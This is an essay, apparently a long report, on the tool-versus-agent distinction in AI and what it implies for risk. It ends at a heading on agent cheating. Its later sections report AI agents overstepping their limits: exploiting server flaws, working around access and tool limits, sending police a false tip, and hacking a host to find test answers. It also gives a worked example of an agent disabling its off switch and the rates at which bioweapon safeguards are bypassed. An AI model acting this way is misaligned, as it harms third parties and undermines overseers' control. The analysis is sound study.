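| System | Acts before a person decides | Intentional stance is useful | Adapts if its actions have different effects | Behaviour suggests an agent |
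|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Borderline | No | About even |
| Nodule detector | No | Hardly | No | Possibly |
| Route planner | No | Hardly | Only if someone updates its data | Possibly |
| Chess engine | Only when it plays | Yes | Only if someone enters the new rules | Yes |
| Driverless car | Yes | Yes | For some changes | Yes |
| Chatbot | Not usually | Sometimes | Often, if someone tells it | Depends on the conversation |
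| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes |

The coding agent does well on every criterion. The thermostat is an agent by the first criterion but not by the third, so people who disagree about it may be using different definitions. The nodule detector is most clearly a tool by the first and third criteria, because a radiologist decides what happens next and the detector receives no information about what its marks lead to. Neither result depends on its inability to recognise a broken rib.

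### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Language models are difficult to classify partly because they may fail at a task through lack of ability or lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities to reach a goal that someone has given it:

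goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were unreliable, so it needed to take several and average them. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could measure a block when that was its only job, then used the result to calculate how tall a tower it should be able to build.

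Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 centimetres tall on average, and a model with this measuring ability should be able to build one 18 centimetres tall. If its tower is 17 centimetres tall, its score is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or 0.67. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

Most of the models scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Prompts that encouraged the models to try harder helped only somewhat. Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025 and could not properly evaluate reasoning models, which kept inventing the results of their actions, so the scores are weak evidence about today's coding agents. The measure also doesn't account for who carries out the plan. A chatbot could use all its ability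 on a question and still leave every action to the user.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues examined both a model's behaviour and its internal workings in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. It made more mistakes in larger and more crowded mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was working towards the goal rather than habitually favouring certain directions.

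The model sometimes picked up keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one of them had a useless key, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

While the door was there, "it is trying to reach the goal" and "it is trying to collect the key and reach the goal" predicted the same moves. The stars and moons example had the same problem, because shape and position both gave the right answer for every training picture. To tell which description is correct, an observer needs a situation where they predict different moves, and may not think of one.

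Arghal and colleagues therefore trained small classifiers to read information from the model's internal calculations. The classifiers recovered a rough map, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and some of the model's upcoming moves. The calculations contained more about the layout and later steps before the model reasoned about its move, and mostly concerned the next move afterwards. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this internal map, mistakes included. This is better evidence of goal-directedness than behaviour alone, but it comes from one small model in a simple world. Reading a map from a network also doesn't prove that the network uses it.

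### Levels of autonomy

Autonomy is how much a system may do without a person's approval, so it depends on the settings as well as the model. Engineers have long rated it in levels. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work came first, and the car industry has its own levels for automated driving. *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, rates performance and breadth, and also treats autonomy as a central dimension.

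Liu and colleagues use five levels devised by Feng and colleagues, each named for the user's role. A coding agent could work at any of them.

| Level | The user's role | How a coding agent might work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Directs every action | Renames a variable when told to |
| 2. Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent | Writes one part while the user writes another |
| 3. Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | Asks which database the user prefers |
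| 4. Approver | Gives permission in specified risky situations | Asks before it deletes data |
| 5. Observer | Can only monitor | Writes, tests and releases the program by itself |

The same model could be used at all five levels. A company can move it from the fourth level to the fifth by turning off a request for permission, without making it more intelligent.

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) rejects the idea that autonomy is a scale. It argues that the important distinction is between producing one answer and running in a loop, in which the program takes an action, observes the result and chooses the next action. On this view, a model either runs in such a loop or it doesn't. The loop does matter, because without it a system can't adjust to the results of its actions. But one program in a loop might stop for approval after every action and another after every thousand, and the five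 levels capture that difference.

### The objection that "tool-like" has no agreed meaning

Because there are so many criteria, some people doubt that "tool-like" means anything definite. They think researchers are still far from a distinction between tools and agents that is precise enough to support predictions, and they compare the problem to asking what separates living from non-living matter.

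Lawmakers have no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI either, according to Osmond and Jego's comparison of eleven laws and policy frameworks. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reserves the term for systems that coordinate several agents, which excludes a single program working alone, however capable it is. The EU's AI Act doesn't define the term.

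Practical checklists have a similar problem. In the one Liu and colleagues use, a system has minimal agency if it has a goal, receives information and can affect its surroundings. It is fully agentic if it also works in repeated cycles, adapts to feedback and has a stopping condition. But they drop the requirement to affect surroundings for types of system it doesn't apply to, such as assistants that answer questions. Such an assistant can therefore have minimal agency without being able to act, although Karnofsky would call it a tool.

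*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents in principle, even with a complete record of their behaviour. A system generally has many interpretations as an agent, each with different beliefs and goals, and treating it as an agent at all is optional.

One reply to the complaint about borderline cases is that agency comes in degrees. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but they agree that cats are and stones aren't. Similarly, the thermostat may have no clear classification, but a coding agent that spends a day rewriting a program differs from a route planner on all four criteria. This answers the complaint, but it doesn't give regulators a number they could use. The criteria can also rank systems differently, as the disagreements over the nodule detector and the frozen driving program show.

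Another reply is that agency can belong to a whole deployment instead of the model inside it. When a trading program uses a calculator to decide what to buy, the program is an agent and the calculator is still a tool. Osmond and Jego similarly argue that a very advanced language model that only generates text has no agency, while an older, smaller one is highly agentic if it runs in a loop and can change a database. They may understate how much the model matters, because a loop accomplishes little if the model in it can't keep to a plan. But they are right that nobody can tell from the model alone what it will be able to do.

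Suppose a hospital adds a short script that books a follow-up scan for every patient whose malignancy score is above some threshold. The detector is still a tool, with the same weights and list of findings, but the hospital now has a system that acts on patients before any radiologist has looked at the scan. The detector's narrowness does not prevent hospitals or companies from adding such scripts.

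### Narrow agents and general tools

Whether a system is a tool or an agent depends on who carries out the action, not on how narrow the system is. By that standard, there are real examples of narrow tools, general tools, narrow agents and general agents.

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | eyonis LCS, which reports lung nodules to a radiologist | A Waymo car, which drives passengers without a human driver |
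| General | GPT-5 when it answers questions and has no access to other software | Claude Code, which can edit files and run programs |

The Waymo car shows that claim 4 does not follow from claim 3. It can't write a letter or read a chest scan, so it is not generally intelligent by any of the definitions compared earlier, but it chooses and carries out thousands of actions on each journey and adjusts to other traffic. GPT-5 shows that claim 3 does not follow from claim 4 either. It can do a far wider range of tasks than the car, but when it only answers questions, it leaves the action to the user.

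A defender of the argument could reply that the car isn't a real agent. Kenton and colleagues mention a much more demanding definition from Ngo, who expects a goal-directed system to have traits such as self-awareness, planning, coherence and flexibility. If flexibility means competence at a wide range of tasks, no narrow system can be an agent, and claim 4 follows from claim 3 by definition. But a car that drives itself through a city would then be a tool, and calling something a tool would no longer imply that a person decides what it does.

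## Whether AI tools tend to become agents

A hospital can make its nodule detector part of an agent by adding a script that books follow-up scans. The argument's fourth claim, that the detector is a tool, could therefore be true when the hospital buys the detector and false a year later. How reassuring the claim is depends on who has a reason to make such changes.

In 2012, Karnofsky expected general AI to be a tool by default. Yudkowsky doubted that a powerful tool would be much easier to make safe than an agent, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern later argued that tools would lose out to agents. Other researchers have proposed ways to get the benefits of general AI without building a general agent.

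### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program that works out what the user wants, predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores the outcomes and reports the best action. Yudkowsky replied that each step involves a hard problem, and that anyone building an agent would face much the same problems.

No program can check every possible action, so a tool has to take shortcuts, and its answer depends partly on which plans it finds that way. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. People did this by working out the puzzle's structure and writing new software. A tool that did better than people at such problems would have to do original research, which is very different from comparing routes on a map.

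Another difficulty is deciding what makes the tool's report to the user good. Suppose the designers reward accurate predictions and cheap solutions. A commenter imagined a patient asking such a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient despairs and dies by suicide. The prediction was correct, and the disease is gone at no cost. If the designers reward good outcomes instead, the tool may give a false report because a user who believes it will act in the way that scores best.

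A person may also be unable to check the plan. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can tell from reading the sequence whether the protein will fold as predicted.

Specifying a request now looks easier than it did in 2012. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, an online discussion from 2023, describes a standard example in which a machine told to fill a cauldron floods the room. One commenter pointed out that ChatGPT interprets most requests with a good deal of common sense, but still thought deception was a valid concern. Yudkowsky's examples involved programs that search for the highest score on a formula, whereas a language model doesn't need a formula for every request.

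The difficulty of checking has changed less, and it varies by task. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, however hard the proof was to find. Researchers can test a protein on cells before giving it to a patient. But nobody can fully test a plan to reorganise a country's hospitals without carrying much of it out. If the person approving such a plan can't judge it, the approval adds little protection.

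*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might recommend its own conversion into an agent. The argument is that a planning tool looks for the best use of its owner's resources, including the tool itself, and for almost any goal, a good plan would be to let the tool pursue the goal directly. The "want" in the title is figurative. One commenter objected that a tool told to make a million paperclips and then stop wouldn't create an agent that carried on making them. Another replied that a tool can suggest such a plan and then stop.

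This could happen only with a tool that makes open-ended plans and takes its own abilities into account. A nodule detector returns only locations and scores, so it cannot make such a recommendation. But if a user asks a conversational model how to save time on email, it may well suggest that it could answer the messages itself.

### The cost of waiting for approval

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives an economic reason for people to accept that offer. When a person has to approve every action,

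time per task = machine time + approval time

Suppose a program takes ten minutes to prepare an order and a person takes ten minutes to approve it. If the program becomes ten times as fast, the total falls from 20 minutes to 11, which is only 1.8 times as fast. Even an instantaneous program could only double the speed. As the program gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay. If the company drops the approval, the program that is ten times as fast finishes the order in one minute.

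People can also become a source of errors. In "advanced chess", where each player works with a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. As the programs improved, players let them choose more of the moves. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, including mistakes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

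Customers also usually want the result, not just advice on how to get it. Drivers, in one of Gwern's examples, would rather be driven than get excellent directions. Gwern concludes that people will prefer agents to tools unless the agents are considerably worse, though regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop their adoption.

Breast screening shows both the pressure to let AI act on its own and a reason to resist it. In the Swedish trial, AI support saved radiologists much of their reading, but every examination still had at least one human reader. Letting the program clear the lowest-risk women by itself would save many more readings, but nobody would look at those women's images, and a health service may decide that the saving isn't worth it. In high-frequency trading, by contrast, a firm that waits for a person to approve each order can't compete. The strength of Gwern's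 economic argument therefore depends on how harmful delays and mistakes are.

### Choosing what to examine and what to learn from

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because choosing what to compute, observe and learn from is a decision problem. A program that makes those choices well can get better answers from the same resources.

A recogniser that divides a scan into 1,000 patches might take one second to analyse a patch in detail and a hundredth of a second to analyse it roughly. Analysing every patch in detail would take 1,000 seconds. Analysing every patch roughly and then the 20 most suspicious ones in detail would take 10 + 20 = 30 seconds. The recogniser could use the time saved to analyse those 20 far more carefully, but it would miss any nodule in the other patches.

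Choosing examples to learn from can save even more. Suppose doctors follow up every spot above a certain diameter, and a program has to learn that cut-off, which lies somewhere between 0 and 32 millimetres. It can ask a doctor to label a spot of 16 millimetres. If the answer is "follow up", the cut-off is below 16, so the program asks about 8, and so on. Each label halves the remaining range:

32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

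Five labels are enough to find the cut-off to within a millimetre if the doctor makes no mistakes. With spots of random sizes, the program would need about 60 labels to narrow the range as far on average, because most of the spots would be too far from the cut-off to help. Halving the range again takes only one more label when the program chooses the spots, but about twice as many labels in total when they are random. Real recognition problems are more complicated, but methods based on this idea, known as active learning, can greatly reduce the number of labels people have to supply.

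Gwern uses the Go program AlphaGo as an example of learning by acting. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which took it to a professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could try positions that weren't in the records and find out who won.

Gwern gives a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can choose to do nothing except report an answer, so it can always match a tool and will sometimes beat it. Gwern notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also covers only performance. An agent that could behave like a tool may not, and its owner may care more about that than about a few points of accuracy.

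A larger problem is that Gwern counts very different things as actions. The recogniser that picks 20 patches makes decisions, but they affect only its own calculations, and the radiologist still decides what happens to the patient. A program that asks for labels takes up a doctor's time, and one that orders new scans exposes patients to radiation. AlphaGo's self-play took place entirely inside a computer, and a person can use the finished program just to analyse a game. Gwern's argument gives developers good reasons to let a system make choices during perception and training, but much weaker reasons to let the finished system act on the world without approval.

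### Drexler's network of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that general capability doesn't require a general agent. He pictured AI as a growing collection of services, each of which does a bounded task with limited time and resources, then returns the result. Some would help design, train and test others. The collection would be general because it could produce a new service whenever someone needed one, even if no single program had every skill or pursued a lasting goal. Gwern summarises the forecast as narrow tools outcompeting agents economically despite the benefits of agency.

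Under this model, a hospital could use several services to read a chest scan instead of one program that understood everything in it. One service could find nodules, another could find fractures, a third could compare the scan with earlier ones, and a fourth could draft the report. The broken rib would then appear in the report, and a radiologist would still decide what to do. If doctors wanted to check for another condition, a development service could train a detector for it.

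In the model, a system can have broad abilities without being an agent, but it may still become one, because someone has to connect the services and the connections can create an agent. For example, a scheduling service might book another scan whenever the nodule service is uncertain, and the nodule service would then read the new scan. Together they choose actions, observe the results and adjust, although each does only a bounded task. Waiting for a person between services also slows the work, so Gwern's economic argument applies to the connections as much as to a single program.

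Developers have since built single models with a far wider range of abilities than the picture of many narrow services would suggest. GPT-5 can translate, write programs and answer medical questions without a separate service for each. Drexler's proposal works better as advice about using such a model, because a company can give each copy a limited task, a deadline and only the permissions it requires for that task.

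### How Scientist AI is meant to work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single, highly intelligent system that would not be an agent. Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers behind modern neural networks, leads the project. The paper argues that the dangerous kind of agency requires intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act on the world). The proposed system, Scientist AI, would have intelligence but no goals, and could only report probabilities.

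It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories:

probability of an answer = sum over theories of (probability of the theory given the data × probability of the answer under that theory)

Suppose a spot on a scan is either a harmless infection, with a probability of 0.7, or a cancer, with a probability of 0.3. A doctor's note then says that the spot is harmless. Doctors write this about 90% of infections and, by mistake, about 30% of cancers. The chance of such a note was 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72, and the chance that it is right is 0.7 × 0.9 ÷ 0.72 = 0.875. If infections shrink within three months 80% of the time and cancers 5% of the time, the probability that this spot will shrink is

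0.875 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.05 ≈ 0.71

A language model trained to continue medical records learns what doctors tend to write, which here corresponds to the 0.72 figure. Scientist AI is meant to treat the note as evidence and estimate whether the spot really is harmless. Its designers therefore want to rewrite its training data so that "the spot is harmless" becomes "a doctor wrote that the spot is harmless". They hope that a system trained to explain what people write, instead of imitating it, won't pick up human drives such as self-preservation.

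*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds a requirement called consequence invariance. Training must never reward or select a version of the system for what its predictions cause. If a system that forecasts bank failures announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. A developer who rewarded the system for correct forecasts could therefore teach it to cause failures. Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed set of data, so the bank's collapse could not affect that training run.

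The system still has to handle forecasts that influence the events they predict, since "the bank will fail" and "the bank will survive" might each come true if published. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. In the 2026 paper, separate code chooses between such forecasts, using explicit rules that people can inspect.

One planned use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail for AI agents. The agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the chance of harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if the risk is too high. The 2026 paper applies a similar check to the system's own answers by comparing the odds of harm if it answers with the odds if it stays silent. If the chance of harm is 1% with silence and 5% with an answer, answering multiplies the odds by (5 ÷ 95) ÷ (1 ÷ 99), or about 5.2. The system withholds the answer if that number is above the limit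 its operators have set.

The proposal also addresses Gwern's point about choosing what to learn. Scientist AI could estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce its uncertainty. For example, an experiment would settle which of two equally likely theories is right if they predict opposite results, but would be useless for choosing between them if they predict the same result. People could then decide which experiments to run, so the system would get much of the benefit of active learning without running experiments itself. It would be slower than an agent that ran its own experiments, so the economic argument still applies.

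### Objections to Scientist AI

The easiest way to defeat the design is to build an agent around it. As Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025, a user could repeatedly ask the predictor what an agent would do to achieve some goal, use a program to carry out each answer, and feed the results into the next question. The whole system would then have goals even though the predictor had none. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a second copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, and add that technical measures need support from laws and treaties. A user who controls the software could remove the second copy.

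Another objection is that even a pure predictor can gain from influencing the world. Genewein and colleagues point out that a question-answering system that aims to minimise its future errors has an incentive to make the future more predictable, or to manipulate users into asking easier questions. Consequence invariance addresses this directly, because the system gets no reward for the accuracy of its forecasts after release. This works only if developers follow the rule strictly. Even choosing between two versions by how well their published forecasts turned out would break it.

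Training could also produce a system with hidden goals by accident. The main theorem in the 2026 paper puts a limit on this risk:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The paper groups the predictors that training could start from according to their training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the limit is 1, which offers no reassurance.

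Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many mutually consistent false assurances of safety, which a random predictor would hardly ever produce. They argue that C is small because training never rewards harm. Both arguments are plausible, but neither gives a measured value of R or C for a real system. Training is a powerful search that can find patterns nobody intended to reward, as it did when the pneumonia network learned to recognise hospitals. The theorem is useful because it shows what researchers would have to measure, but it isn't yet evidence that a particular system is safe.

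The theorem also doesn't cover the risks from deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by poor data, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. A network could also hold information that it can't put into words, and by the paper's own account, its method only partly solves that problem.

### The state of LawZero's work in 2026

Bengio launched a non-profit laboratory, LawZero, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) reported that the laboratory had 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months.

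The theory behind Scientist AI is more developed than the system itself. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that rewrites the training data, but doesn't give a complete method for meeting them. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia, which it will use to train and evaluate core components at scale. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described Scientist AI as under construction. It is therefore too early to say whether a system built this way could match the best conventional models. This matters because a guardrail much weaker than the agent it monitors might not understand what the agent is planning.

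Even LawZero, the leading project on non-agentic AI, expects its predictor to work alongside AI agents or inside them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions of the predictor as part of the laboratory's current research. *AI Safety* (2026) outlines one possible arrangement, in which an agent proposes a software patch, the predictor forecasts the consequences, and other controls then allow or block the patch.

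### How the 2012 forecast turned out

Karnofsky claimed that a general AI could be a tool, and that this "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". For some years this forecast seemed right, because language models such as GPT-3 and the first version of ChatGPT could handle a wide range of subjects but answered in text, which users then had to act on themselves.

In the 2023 discussion, one commenter credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing such systems, but thought Gwern was winning because people were turning them into agents as fast as possible. Others at the time thought both camps had been wrong, because models had become more general than the supporters of tools expected, and with much less agency than the sceptics thought necessary.

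Agents have since taken on much longer tasks. In early 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude could match or beat good programmers on software tasks that took a few hours, while people were still better at longer ones. By 2026, Genewein and colleagues could cite an AI run that translated a program of about 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. Another run found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux and drafted patches for them, and others produced the proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. These were exceptional and probably expensive projects, so they are better evidence of what agents can do than of how people normally use them.

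Karnofsky was right that general AI could be a tool. GPT-5 answering questions is an example, at least by a moderate standard of generality. But his claim held for only a few years as a forecast of what developers would build. Companies now sell the same models both as assistants that answer questions and as agents that carry out tasks.

Gwern's economic forecast has done well, but the forecast about intelligence has a more mixed record. Language models gained most of their breadth by predicting text from a fixed collection, which is close to the passive learning that Gwern expected to fall behind. This method went much further than Gwern's essay would suggest. Developers then improved on it by adding reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gets rewards for good results. Genewein and colleagues describe large amounts of reinforcement learning as part of current practice.

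### What was necessary and what was a choice

Developers moved towards agents partly for technical reasons. A model that can't run the code it writes makes many mistakes, as a programmer would. Long tasks need feedback because a small error near the start can ruin everything that follows. But feedback doesn't require access to the outside world, and developers decided separately how much access to give.

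| What developers added | Technical reason for it | What they could still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | Many errors appear only when a program runs | Whether to keep the program on an isolated computer |
| Searching the web | Training data goes out of date | Whether the model can only read pages or can also submit forms |
| Changing live files and accounts | Little, if the user needs only an answer or a draft | Which changes to allow |
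| Acting without approval | Some tasks can't wait for a person | Which actions still need permission |

A coding agent could write a program on an isolated computer, test it there for a week and then hand it to a person. It would be an agent while it worked, but nothing outside that computer would change until someone accepted the result. This arrangement would do little to limit the agent's ability to write software, but its owner would lose time and have to pay someone who could judge the work.

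Genewein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about more advanced systems. They think a system could in theory be highly intelligent without being an agent, but they expect the most influential systems to be fully autonomous agents because human oversight is slow and expensive. This forecast depends on what people will pay for, which laws, insurance costs or a serious accident could change.

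The technical reasons hardly apply to a nodule detector, which has no long task to complete or program to debug, but the economic reason does, because radiologists' time is expensive and a hospital could save some of it by acting on the detector's scores automatically.

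## What the distinction implies for assessing risk

The argument's last claim is that a system like the nodule detector poses little of the risk people fear. This is right if the risk they fear is loss of control. A hospital that finds the detector unreliable can switch it off, and the detector will do nothing to prevent that. The usual reasons for worrying about loss of control apply to systems that pursue outcomes and might resist correction.

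### The instrumental-goal argument

An instrumental goal is something, such as money, that is worth having because it helps achieve something else. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that very different AI systems would share some of these goals, and Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence*. The argument has roughly four premises.

1. The system pursues an outcome and chooses whichever actions make that outcome most likely.
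2. For almost any outcome, it helps to keep running, to keep the same goal, and to gain money, computing power or access.
3. The system is capable enough to work this out and act on it.
4. The outcome differs from what the people responsible for the system want, so they will try to correct it.

If all four are true, the system has a reason to stop people from correcting it, even though nobody gave it that aim.

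Suppose an agent working on a long project has a 90% chance of success if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that its owner will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 80% × 90% = 72%. Disabling the switch takes time and lowers the chance of success from 90% to 85%, which is still better than 72%. An agent that compares plans only by their chance of success will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no fear of being switched off.

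Developers could subtract a penalty for touching the switch. A penalty of 0.5 would lower that plan's score to 0.35. But the agent might find a way to keep running that the penalty doesn't cover, such as persuading its owner to leave it on.

A more basic objection is that today's models may not choose actions this way. They learn from human writing and from rewards on many tasks, and they may have learned to accept correction along the way. The second premise is also weaker for short tasks, because an agent that finishes in a minute gains little from protecting its off switch. The argument gives a reason why a capable agent with a long task might resist correction, but no estimate of how likely a particular agent is to do so.

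The nodule detector doesn't meet the first premise, because it marks spots without regard to what happens as a result. A driverless car meets the first premise, because it chooses actions to reach a destination, but it fails the third, because it would have to understand much more than driving to work out that a regulator could end its journeys. Narrowness therefore gives some protection against loss of control even when a system is an agent.

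*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. The instrumental-goal argument applies to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues outcomes that conflict with human values. Systemic risks, such as mass unemployment, come from the way societies adopt AI and can arise even when every system works as intended. Misuse and systemic risks can both arise from tools, so the argument's last claim needs testing against actual harms from tools and agents, both narrow and general.

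### A wrongful arrest after a face recognition search

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft of watches from a shop that he had nothing to do with. A face recognition program had compared a blurry image from the shop's security video with a database of photographs, and an old driving licence photo of Williams was among the possible matches. A security contractor who had watched the video, but had not witnessed the theft, then picked Williams out of a set of photographs. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. The American Civil Liberties Union helped him sue, and in a 2024 settlement the police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face recognition result alone.

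The program was a narrow tool that returned possible matches, and people made every decision that followed. They trusted it too much, and their check on it was weaker than it looked. The program had searched for faces that resembled the thief's, so it was likely to return an innocent lookalike. Asking someone to compare that person with the same video mostly repeated the program's test.

Scale makes such mistakes more likely:

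expected false matches = number of photographs searched × chance of a false match for each

If a program wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, it will usually be right when it compares a traveller with a single passport photo. If police use it to search for a thief in a database of ten million photographs, it will produce about ten false matches, and if the thief isn't in the database, every match will be false.

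A program ten times as accurate would produce about one false match in the same search, but the police might trust that match more. Greater accuracy also makes deliberate misuse easier, because a government that wants to identify everyone at a protest needs a program that rarely makes mistakes. Superhuman recognition is therefore a reason to worry more about misuse, even though the program has no goals.

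### Driverless cars in a construction closure

Waymo's cars are narrow agents with a good safety record. In the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which Fortune reported in November 2026, the cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over the same distance. As with radiologists, the result depends on which drivers the company chose for comparison, but the difference is large.

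That same month, California barred the cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, so these mistakes would not appear in its injury figures.

Cars that run the same software also tend to make the same mistakes. When a human driver misreads a road closure, the next driver may well read it correctly, but a whole fleet can misread the same one. A fleet with a low average crash rate can therefore still have occasional failures that involve many cars at once.

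Driving around a police car was a dangerous failure by an agent, but it was not loss of control. The car may have treated the patrol cars as obstacles on the way to its destination, which is a simpler explanation than resistance to correction. The people responsible for the cars could still correct them. The state imposed its ban, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

### Persuasion and dangerous knowledge

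A chatbot that only writes text is a general tool, but its text can be very persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Human review, which is supposed to make tools safer than agents, gives less protection when a tool writes persuasive text, because the text can change the reviewer's judgement. A radiologist can check a spot that a tool has flagged against the scan, but someone who has just read a moving appeal may have nothing to check it against.

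A company can also run a chatbot on a scale that no team of canvassers could match. Suppose a canvasser has 30 conversations a day and gets three donations. A chatbot three times as effective would get nine donations from 30 conversations and 9,000 from 30,000, so most of the increase would come from the number of conversations. The model could help a charity raise money for vaccines or help a fraudster rob pensioners without having any goal of its own.

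General tools also contain knowledge that people can misuse. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security company, measures how often a single attempt to get help with biological weapons gets past a model's safeguards. The figure is 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker can try more than once:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^(number of attempts)

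If each attempt has a 2.9% chance of getting past the safeguards, 24 independent attempts have about a 51% chance of getting past them at least once (1 − 0.971^24). This estimate is too pessimistic if a model that refuses one version of a request usually refuses similar ones. Even an answer that gets past the safeguards may not be enough to make a weapon. A nodule detector can't give such an answer however many times someone tries, so its narrowness protects against this kind of misuse. GPT-6.2 Astra would pose the risk even if it could only answer questions.

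### General agents on the internet

General agents are the existing systems most like those in the instrumental-goal argument. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

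According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a form for tips about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. On July 18, the model used it to tell the police that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The police marked the tip as spam and didn't investigate it. They called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

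The false tip became a problem because Haiku could send it. If Haiku had written the same words as a draft for a person to approve, the tip would probably not have been sent.

In more serious incidents, Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic examined the incidents and found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was willing "to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task".

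Agents from OpenAI did something similar in July. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), they broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

These incidents support the second premise of the instrumental-goal argument, because agents gained access to systems nobody had offered them when doing so helped with an assigned task. They are weaker evidence for the conclusion, because Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and none of these accounts describes a model trying to prevent this. But correction depends on people noticing a problem, and the false tip went unnoticed for weeks.

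### How often agents cheat

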